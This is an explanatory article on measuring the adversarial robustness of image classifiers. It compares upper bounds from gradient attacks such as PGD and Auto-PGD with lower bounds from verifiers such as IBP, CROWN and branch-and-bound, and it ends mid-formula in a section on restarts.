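# Measuring adversarial robustness: choosing strong attacks and comparing them with verified bounds

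## Adversarial accuracy and the two numbers that bracket it

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each of a fixed list of classes, then predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported hard-to-see changes that caused wrong predictions for every image and every network tested. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly when noise made them hardly readable, while deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

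*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every step raises the score, so it rises by ε·n·m, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a step of 8/255 in each raises the score by about 96m. Steps in random directions would mostly cancel out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with steps the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

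Adversarial robustness remains an unsolved problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a conventionally trained network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the unmodified test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network's accuracy falls to 0% once an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. That network is easy to assess because the attack leaves no image correctly classified. Most networks built for robustness withstand attacks on some images and fail on others. Researchers want to know the share of test inputs that such a network classifies correctly at every point the attacker could reach. They cannot check all those points one by one, so they bracket the number. They get an upper bound from an attack, an algorithm that searches for a misclassified point,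 and a lower bound from a verifier, an algorithm that tries to prove that no such point exists.

### The threat model and the margin

Any such number presupposes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on one because without it nobody can refute a claim of robustness. In the setting most common in this research, the attacker wants any wrong class at all, knows the network completely, weights included, and may change every input value as long as no single value moves by more than a perturbation radius ε. Measuring distance by the largest single change is the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) norm. For an image x with d values scaled between 0 and 1, the allowed region is a small box:

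B(x, ε) = { x′ in [0, 1]^d : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

Typical radii are 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

The box is a crude model of a real attacker, who might rotate a picture or stick something on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues call the model highly limited but defend it because it is precise enough to compute with, and because a network that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Robustness inside the box does not imply robustness to those attacks.

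Whether an input is robust comes down to one quantity. The margin at a point x′ is the score of the true class y minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of fᵢ(x′)

A negative margin is a misclassification, so the input is robust if the smallest margin in the box is above zero. Random sampling is a poor way to find that minimum. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

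*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes how attacks bound this minimum from above and verifiers bound it from below. An attack returns a point in the box, and the margin there is at least the minimum. A verifier returns a number guaranteed to be no greater than the minimum. The input is broken if the attack's margin is negative, with the point as a counterexample, and provably robust if the verifier's bound is positive. If the attack's best margin is above zero and the verifier's bound is below zero, we still don't know whether the input is robust.

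### Four accuracies and their order

Counting over a test set turns these verdicts into percentages:

- Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with no perturbation.
- True adversarial accuracy is the share that it gets right at every point within the radius.
- Attack accuracy is the share that a given attack fails to break.
- Certified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves robust.

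Papers use these names inconsistently. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the true quantity. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, defines the term the same way, but the figures it reports under that name come from attacks and are therefore attack accuracies.

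The four always stand in the same order:

certified ≤ true ≤ attack ≤ clean

The proof compares sets of inputs. A sound verifier never certifies an input that has a counterexample, so every certified input is truly robust. A truly robust input has no counterexample to find, so it survives every attack. And the unperturbed image itself lies in the box, so an input that the network already gets wrong counts as broken before any attack starts, and every surviving input must have been correct to begin with. Each set sits inside the next, and dividing their sizes by the number of test inputs gives the inequality. (Probabilistic certificates from randomized smoothing, which classify many noisy copies of an input and hold only up to a small chosen chance of error, are a different kind of guarantee.)

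A correctly classified input can therefore be broken, proved robust or undecided. It cannot be both broken and proved robust unless the verifier is faulty. The inputs that survive the attack are the proved ones plus the undecided ones, so the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy equals the undecided share. This holds only if the attack and the verifier run on the same inputs at the same radius, and verification can take so much compute that researchers are tempted to use a small subset. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced a fast verifier, cites an older verifier that needed 5,400 GPU-hours for 200 test images. If certified accuracy is measured on 200 images and attack accuracy on 10,000, the difference between them includes sampling error as well as the undecided share.

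In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 300 of the 900, a verifier proves 550 robust, and 50 remain undecided.

| Quantity | Count | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation (clean) | 900 | 90% |
| Not broken by the attack | 600 | 60% |
| Proved robust (certified) | 550 | 55% |
| Undecided | 50 | 5% |

True adversarial accuracy lies between 55% and 60%. The denominator includes the 100 images that the network misclassified before any attack. Dividing by 900 instead would raise the upper bound from the attack to 66.7% with no change in the network. If a stronger attack breaks 20 of the 50 undecided images and a better verifier proves the other 30 robust, both bounds become 58%, which is then the exact adversarial accuracy on the test set. Neither bound applies to images outside that set.

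A complete verifier closes the gap in principle, because with enough time it either proves an input robust or returns a counterexample. But Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only some queries, although a longer limit lets it resolve more.

### Three ways to train, three kinds of bracket

The width of the bracket depends heavily on how the network was trained. Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified images, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class. This objective does not include the neighbouring points in the box, and the network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% attack accuracy is a typical result.

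Adversarial training computes the loss on the output of an attack instead of the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a min-max problem. The inner problem is to find the perturbation with the highest loss, for which the paper uses the gradient attack PGD, and the outer problem is to find weights that make that loss small. Because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

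Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A fast verifier computes this bound for the whole box at every training step. The resulting networks are much easier to verify but usually less accurate on clean images. Most recent methods combine such a bound with the loss from an attack, which improves accuracy but means the training loss is no longer a strict upper bound.

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer architecture with each of these last methods. The table below shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

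| Training | Clean | Attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72% |
| Certified, interval bounds only | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| Certified, interval bounds blended with PGD | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |

For the second network, the two bounds are nearly equal. For the first, the bracket is almost useless, because true adversarial accuracy could be anything from near zero to 72.41%. Even the "about 0%" is rough, since it is based on the verifier certifying none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten are representative, the certified share could still be as high as about a quarter. Li and colleagues add that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for some small networks with strong empirical defences, so a low certified figure for an adversarially trained network may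 reflect the amount of computation the proof requires more than any weakness in the network.

### What weak tools do to the numbers

Both bounds depend on the tool as well as the network. In the invented example, a weaker attack that broke only 200 images would have raised the same network's attack accuracy to 70%, and a weaker verifier that proved only 400 would have lowered its certified accuracy to 40%.

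The upward error of weak attacks has misled researchers more often. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain it by comparison with ordinary testing. The loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, too high as often as too low in the long run. The loss under an attack is never higher than the worst-case loss and may be far lower. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

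obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Here L is the true adversarial risk of a model with weights θ, and L̂ is the risk measured with attack f. A defence can achieve a low L̂ either by having few counterexamples or by making them hard for f to find, and L̂ alone is not enough to tell which.

Uesato and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how weak attacks can distort a ranking. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean an image before classification, had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, 28 points higher than the 47% reported for an adversarially trained network. Stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%. For the adversarially trained network, Uesato and colleagues could report only that the true figure was under 47%. These results do not prove that the adversarially trained network is more robust, because both new figures are upper bounds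 and no verifier had established a lower bound for that network. Running the same attack on every model does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on all models, so a shared attack may be strong on one network and weak on another.

Weak verifiers, by contrast, underestimate adversarial accuracy. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, checked one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Simple interval bounds certified 44.12% of the test images, and a much slower exact solver certified 50.02%. Even 50.02% may be too low, because when the exact solver ran out of time on an image, they tried a looser approximation of the same problem, and if that failed too they counted the image as if an attack had broken it. The gap between verifiers can be much larger. On a benchmark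 of 100 verification queries for one small CIFAR-10 network, with an hour allowed for each, *Beta-CROWN* left 3% unresolved, while one earlier complete verifier left 36% and another 68%.

One network is definitely more robust than another on a given test set if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's attack accuracy. In the results of Mao and colleagues, the blended network's certified accuracy is 64.41%, which exceeds the 56.10% attack accuracy of the network trained on interval bounds alone. The same comparison doesn't settle whether the blended network or the adversarially trained one is more robust, because neither's certified accuracy exceeds the other's attack accuracy.

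Even when two networks are tested with the same tools, the results may not show which is more robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared its own certified training method with a rival on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using the same standard attack ensemble (AutoAttack) and the same verifier for both. The rival had higher attack accuracy (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Because 10.17% of the rival's test images were undecided, its true adversarial accuracy could lie anywhere between 59.80% and 69.97%. That interval contains the whole of the other method's, so either network could be the more robust.

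## What attacks and verifiers can prove in theory

Most networks in this research consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). It is called active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. As long as no neuron switches state, the network is a linear function of its input. The margin can also be written as a ReLU network, even though it contains a maximum over the rival classes, because max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*).

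A margin with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the methods differ:

f(x) = 1 − a·ReLU(x − 0.5) − a·ReLU(−x − 0.5)

The clean input is 0 and the radius is 1, so x runs from −1 to 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons are inactive and the margin is 1. Outside that interval, one neuron is active and the margin falls with slope a, reaching a minimum of 1 − 0.5a at x = ±1. At a = 1.5 the minimum is 0.25, so the input is robust. At a = 3 it is −0.5, and every x beyond 5/6 on either side is a counterexample.

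### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose a gradient attack starts from the clean input with a = 3. The gradient there is zero, so the attack does not move, and its best margin is 1. The same happens with a = 1.5. The two runs produce identical values and gradients, so we cannot tell the robust input from the vulnerable one by comparing them.

A random start helps because a point drawn uniformly from the interval falls outside the flat region with probability 1/2, and from there each gradient step leads outwards to a counterexample. Ten independent starts would all fail with probability 1/1,024. But this calculation depends on knowing the width of the flat region. If the neurons became active at 0.999 instead of 0.5, and a were large enough to leave a counterexample at the ends, only one start in a thousand would fall outside the flat region. However many starts have failed, some other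 network matches every result so far and has a counterexample at a point the attack never tried.

Anyone can check a successful attack by confirming that the counterexample lies in the box and running it through the network once, however the attacker found it. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one. A verifier can do this because it works from the network's weights, which determine the margin at every point in the box.

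### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Almost certainly, no algorithm can find every counterexample quickly for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in the class.

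Proving membership in NP is the easier half of an NP-completeness proof. Katz and colleagues use the counterexample itself as the certificate, but its coordinates are real numbers, so this requires first showing that they have a short description. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) avoids this with a certificate that lists which neurons are active and which output condition fails. Fixing the neurons' states makes the network linear, so a counterexample with those states exists exactly when a system of linear inequalities has a solution, which linear programming can check in polynomial time. The argument works for the ℓ∞ norm because linear inequalities define the box of allowed inputs, but it fails for Euclidean distance. Since robustness means that no counterexample exists, the robustness question is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a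 short certificate.

For the hard half, Katz and colleagues translate logic into neurons. The starting point is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It supplies n clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables, and asks whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes at least one of the three true in every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three values in clause i, with a negated variable entering as 1 − x, a single ReLU evaluates the clause:

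yᵢ = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The sum of the yᵢ reaches n only if the assignment satisfies every clause.

The difficulty is that network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. The gadget in the paper's appendix for keeping inputs near the two ends does not work as printed, because it outputs 0 at x = 0.5 and the stated condition allows 0. The repair is simple. The expression dⱼ = xⱼ − ReLU(2xⱼ − 1) equals the distance from xⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and a network can use it as a penalty. This also turns the construction into a robustness question. Let the clean input have every coordinate at 1/2, let the radius be 1/2, and let the margin be

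margin(x) = n − Σyᵢ + 3n·Σdⱼ − 1/2

The margin is −1/2 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no such assignment exists, the margin is at least 1/2 everywhere in the box, because at least one clause fails at every corner, and moving away from a corner raises the margin through the penalty by at least as much as it can lower it through the clauses. The clean input always has a positive margin. The input is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution. An attack that never missed a counterexample would solve 3-SAT, so the hardness result applies to attacks as well as verifiers.

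*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, provided that the network may be deep. The hardness therefore does not depend on images having thousands of pixels. The proof stores a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, writing 1 for true and 3 for false, and the layers read the digits one by one. The problem takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three is unknown. The paper also proves that approximating the minimum output to within certain constant errors is NP-hard.

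These results concern the worst case. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of neuron states. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of networks of that size, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using an algorithm that could ignore many of the neurons.

### Soundness, completeness and time limits

A sound verifier never certifies an input that has a counterexample, and a complete verifier eventually decides whether each input has a counterexample. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) defines completeness slightly differently, as the ability to prove every property that holds. An algorithm that certified everything would be complete by that definition, and one that always answered "unknown" would be sound, so neither guarantee is enough on its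 own. Both guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors in real software can break them.

An incomplete verifier can leave an input undecided however long it runs, because its bound may be negative merely through looseness.

With a time limit, a complete verifier is still sound but is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer. If it splits the problem into cases, it has a valid bound for each case at every moment, and the lowest of these is a valid bound for the whole problem. *Beta-CROWN* therefore stops a complete verifier early and uses it as a strong incomplete one.

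### Interval bounds

The cheapest bound in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives each neuron an interval of possible values and ignores every relation between neurons. Gowal and colleagues describe the interval by its centre μ and its half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b maps them to

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′, and a ReLU simply replaces each end by its maximum with 0. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

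In the example, the input has centre 0 and half-width 1. Both neurons receive values between −1.5 and 0.5, so both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5. The output layer subtracts a times each, which gives

f(x) ≥ 1 − 0.5a − 0.5a = 1 − a

At a = 1.5, the IBP bound is −0.5 but the true minimum is 0.25, so IBP fails to certify a robust input. The bound corresponds to both neurons outputting 0.5, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

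Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss at the end of the network. They merge the subtraction of a rival class's score from the true class's score into the last layer and bound the difference directly. Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting would treat them as unrelated. A ten-class problem takes nine lower bounds, one for each rival, and the input is certified if all nine are positive.

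### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's z always has the same sign in the box, the neuron is stable and already linear there. If z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this approach as CROWN, for ReLU and several other activation functions. The lines can differ from neuron to neuron.

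CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight in the margin is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the input remains, leaving a linear function w·x + c that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over a box of radius ε around x₀ is w·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

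Both weights in the example are negative, so only the chords matter, which are 0.25(x + 1) for the first neuron and 0.25(1 − x) for the second. Their sum is 0.5 at every x, so the bound is 1 − 0.5a, which equals the true minimum. Linear relaxation therefore certifies the input at once when a = 1.5.

The example flatters the method. Each chord touches its ReLU at both ends of the interval, and this margin has its minimum at those ends. Consider instead a margin that dips in the middle:

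g(x) = 1 − 1.5·[ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5)]

The bracketed term is a tent function with a peak of 0.5 at x = 0, so the true minimum of g is again 0.25. IBP gives a lower bound of −2. Linear relaxation gives −0.5 even with the best α, because at x = 0 the two chords give 0.75 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the third, while the true values are 0.5 and 0.

The choice of α also affects how tight the bound is. For the output of a single unstable neuron, IBP gives the correct lower bound 0, while CROWN with α = 1 gives l, which is negative. *Fast and Complete* (2020) therefore adjusts α by gradient steps to tighten the bound, a method called α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if these steps stop early, though it may be looser.

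A linear-programming solver can use both possible lower lines, z and 0, together with the chord, which form a triangle around the ReLU. *Beta-CROWN* proves that, for fixed bounds l and u on each neuron, bound propagation with optimal slopes gives the same result as this linear program. Bound propagation can give a tighter bound than the linear program if it also improves l and u during the optimisation. Both methods still lose precision because they treat neurons one at a time. Ferrari and colleagues reduce this loss with constraints on groups of neurons. In the tent example, a joint constraint on the three neurons could rule out the impossible values at x = 0.

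### The mixed-integer encoding

The relaxation becomes exact if the solver also has to decide whether each unstable neuron is active. Tjeng and colleagues give every unstable neuron one variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and describe its output y by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 these inequalities force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, and with δ = 1 they force y = z and z ≥ 0. Stable neurons need no such variable. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives the triangle again, so the relaxed problem differs from the exact one only in not requiring each δ to be 0 or 1.

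The two neurons in the example have four combinations of active and inactive states. With both inactive, the margin is 1. With exactly one active, the minimum margin is 1 − 0.5a. They cannot both be active, since x would have to be above 0.5 and below −0.5. The exact minimum margin is therefore 1 − 0.5a for every positive a.

The number of 0–1 variables depends on how well the solver can bound each neuron beforehand. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and run a slower linear program only where the sign of z is still unclear. On an MNIST network trained to be easy to verify, at radius 0.1, the solver explored 1.9 cases per image on average and took 0.08 seconds once it had the bounds. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the small box around each one, the solver explored 650 cases on average and took 56 seconds. Most neurons are stable within a small box,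 which is why these methods could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs even though verification is hard in the worst case.

### Branch and bound on neurons

General-purpose solvers handle the 0–1 variables by branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier neural-network verifiers are versions of the same search. For the question of robustness it runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, the input is robust.
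2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into the case where it is active and the case where it is inactive.
3. Compute a bound for each case and discard the case if its bound is positive.
4. Evaluate the network at some points along the way. If any has a negative margin, return it as a counterexample and stop.
5. Split the remaining cases again. If none remain, the input is robust.

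The search is exact because the cases together cover the whole box. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that the original problem is satisfiable if and only if at least one subproblem is. The search also ends, because k unstable neurons give at most 2ᵏ final cases. In each of these the network is linear, so a linear program finds the exact minimum.

At a = 1.5, one split on the first neuron is enough even for IBP to prove robustness. If the first neuron is active, x lies between 0.5 and 1, so the second neuron is always inactive and the margin is at least 1 − 0.5a = 0.25. If the first neuron is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0.5. Only the second neuron can then lower the margin, which is still at least 0.25. The margin is positive in both cases, so the input is robust. The tent example also needs only one split, on its middle neuron, if the verifier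 recomputes the other neurons' ranges and uses linear relaxation on each half.

At a = 3 the same split gives −0.5 in both cases. Where the first neuron is active, the margin is 1 − 3(x − 0.5), which is linear and lowest at x = 1. The network actually attains the margin of −0.5 there, so x = 1 is a counterexample and the search stops. The search finds this point in one step, while the gradient attack cannot reach it from the centre.

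In this one-input example, splitting on a neuron also splits the input interval. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, however, halving the range of each value once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input worked well for small problems with few inputs but poorly for large networks, where splitting neurons was more effective.

When a verifier splits on a neuron, the condition that the neuron is active usually cuts the box at an angle. Plain bound propagation drops this condition and keeps the whole box. Suppose IBP recorded only that both neurons in the example are active, without narrowing x. It would put each output between 0 and 0.5 and return 1 − a, which is −0.5 at a = 1.5. No neuron would be left to split, so the verifier could not resolve the case, even though no input satisfies it. *Beta-CROWN* notes that CROWN with branching is likewise incomplete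 because it cannot detect impossible cases.

### How α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB combine bounds with splits

*Beta-CROWN* solves this by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. If the case requires z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz from the linear bound. This never raises the bound at points that meet the condition, so the result stays sound, but a positive β raises it at points that violate the condition. Gradient steps choose the β that raises the bound's minimum most. In the impossible case above, both neurons are linear and the bound is 1 + a. Giving both splits the same β changes it to 1 + a + β, which grows without limit as β increases and so shows that the case is empty. *Beta-CROWN* proves that the resulting search is sound and complete.

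The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), it first tries α-CROWN on the whole problem and branches only if that bound is too loose, continuing until it has an answer or runs out of time. All the bounds reduce to matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once, tens of thousands according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

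The design accepts looser bounds in exchange for speed. On the earlier benchmark of 100 CIFAR-10 queries, an older verifier, which solved a linear program for every case, examined about 1,000 cases per query and took 2,368 seconds on average. With the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, *Beta-CROWN* examined about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds. A better rule, which computes the bounds that would result from splitting each of a few promising neurons, cut this to 208,000 cases and 118 seconds. The choice of neuron affects only the running time, since any order of splits eventually gives the same answer.

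MN-BaB, a verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, does more computation for each bound so that it can split less often. It first runs an ordinary adversarial attack, because a counterexample would make the proof unnecessary. If the attack fails, it computes a linear bound and refines it with constraints on groups of neurons, enforced through multipliers of the same kind as β. MN-BaB also uses these multipliers to choose which neuron to split. A large multiplier indicates that its constraint strongly affects the bound, so MN-BaB splits the neuron with the greatest total influence, adjusted for the computation the split requires.

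Verification remained difficult even with tighter bounds. On an adversarially trained residual network at radius 1/255, MN-BaB certified 23% of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, while the upper bound from attacks was 70%. Ferrari and colleagues explain that larger networks, and those not trained for easy verification, have so many unstable neurons that fixing one as active or inactive changes little.

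MN-BaB also takes a candidate counterexample from every bound it computes. The linear lower bound has its minimum at a corner of the box, and the verifier runs that corner through the real network. In the two-neuron example at a = 3, the linear bound is −0.5 at every x, so all points tie. MN-BaB breaks ties by choosing the lower end, x = −1, where the true margin is −0.5, so it has a counterexample before it makes any split.

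### When a verifier is also an attack

A bound alone does not prove that a counterexample exists. For example, IBP returns −0.5 at a = 1.5, where there is none. A verifier acts as an attack only when it returns a counterexample that anyone can check by running it through the network.

A complete verifier with unlimited time finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. The inputs it fails to break are exactly the robust ones, so its attack accuracy equals the true adversarial accuracy, and no other attack can give a lower figure on the same inputs at the same radius. When it finds no adversarial example, it has proved that none exists within that radius, whereas other attacks have only used up their budget.

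This no longer holds under a time limit, because a simple gradient attack may break inputs that the verifier has not finished checking. A search for a counterexample can also stop at the first negative margin, but a proof has to cover every case, and an algorithm designed for proofs may spend most of its time on cases that contain no counterexample. For this reason, MN-BaB runs an attack first, and some researchers have redesigned branch and bound to search for counterexamples directly.

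## Gradient attacks and controlled comparisons of their settings

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of a loss. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every pixel value at once, so the attacker learns from a single evaluation which way to move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with their linear account of adversarial examples, takes one step:

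x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x))

The sign function turns each component of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full ε, and x′ lands on a corner of the box. If the loss were linear inside the box, no other point in it would have a higher loss. Real networks are not linear, and training on FGSM examples can make the linear approximation much less accurate. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still withstands one-step attacks but its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to about 0%.

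Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD first among attacks with full access to the network, and calls PGD substantially stronger than FGSM.

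### A PGD run step by step

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, set out a general procedure that covers most variants. For one image it runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting point at random from the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and keep only its signs. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves it where it is.
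3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the box by resetting any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest end of that range.
5. Check the margin. If it is negative, stop and return the counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to K steps in all.
6. If the run has failed, start again from a new random point, up to R runs in all.

An image that survives all R runs counts towards attack accuracy. The cost is at most K × R gradient evaluations per image.

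Researchers can vary one of these choices while keeping the network, the images and everything else fixed. Every attack accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lower of two results is always the better estimate, and researchers can rank two settings without knowing the true value. They still can't tell how far the best result is from the true value, however many settings they try. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 defence with 21 combinations of loss and step-size rule, and the lowest attack accuracy was 46.72%. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time then reduced it to 37.54%.

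### Number of steps and step size

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because more steps help only while the loss is still rising. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD on four networks, using fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100 and momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the smallest step sizes, which did not give better final results.

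Very large and very small step sizes both fail. When α is large and fixed, the point jumps back and forth across a nearby maximum without settling on it. With α = ε/100, a pixel value needs 200 steps to cross the box, so the run mostly climbs the slope it started on.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to begin with large steps and reduce them only when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the box. The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which for a budget of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

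- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

A test on 43 networks compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum), giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Average accuracy under attack was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower with Auto-PGD than with the fixed setting that won most often, momentum with a step of ε/4, depending on the loss. These gains come from the whole Auto-PGD rule, including its return to the best point found, not just from its shrinking steps.

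Step size can matter much more on a particular network than it does on average. Under plain PGD with the DLR loss, a standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had accuracies under attack of 46.49%, 46.30% and 48.13% at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. A network from a defence called bilateral adversarial training had 61.40%, 53.79% and 38.23%. The attack was strongest at ε/4 on the first network and at 2ε on the second, so no single fixed step size suits both. On the second network, even Auto-PGD did slightly worse than constant steps of 2ε, which move each pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein regard such an attack as an informed random search, and suspect that defences of this kind distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient ascent fails.

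The evidence on replacing the sign step is mixed. Gowal and colleagues got their most consistent results with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value, and found it less sensitive to the step size. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried Adam in eight attacks on six networks, and it weakened all eight attacks. The two results may not conflict, because Xie, Zheng and colleagues used a single initial step size for Adam, whereas Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning it for each network.

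### How quickly restarts help

Suppose that each run on a given image succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of R runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^R

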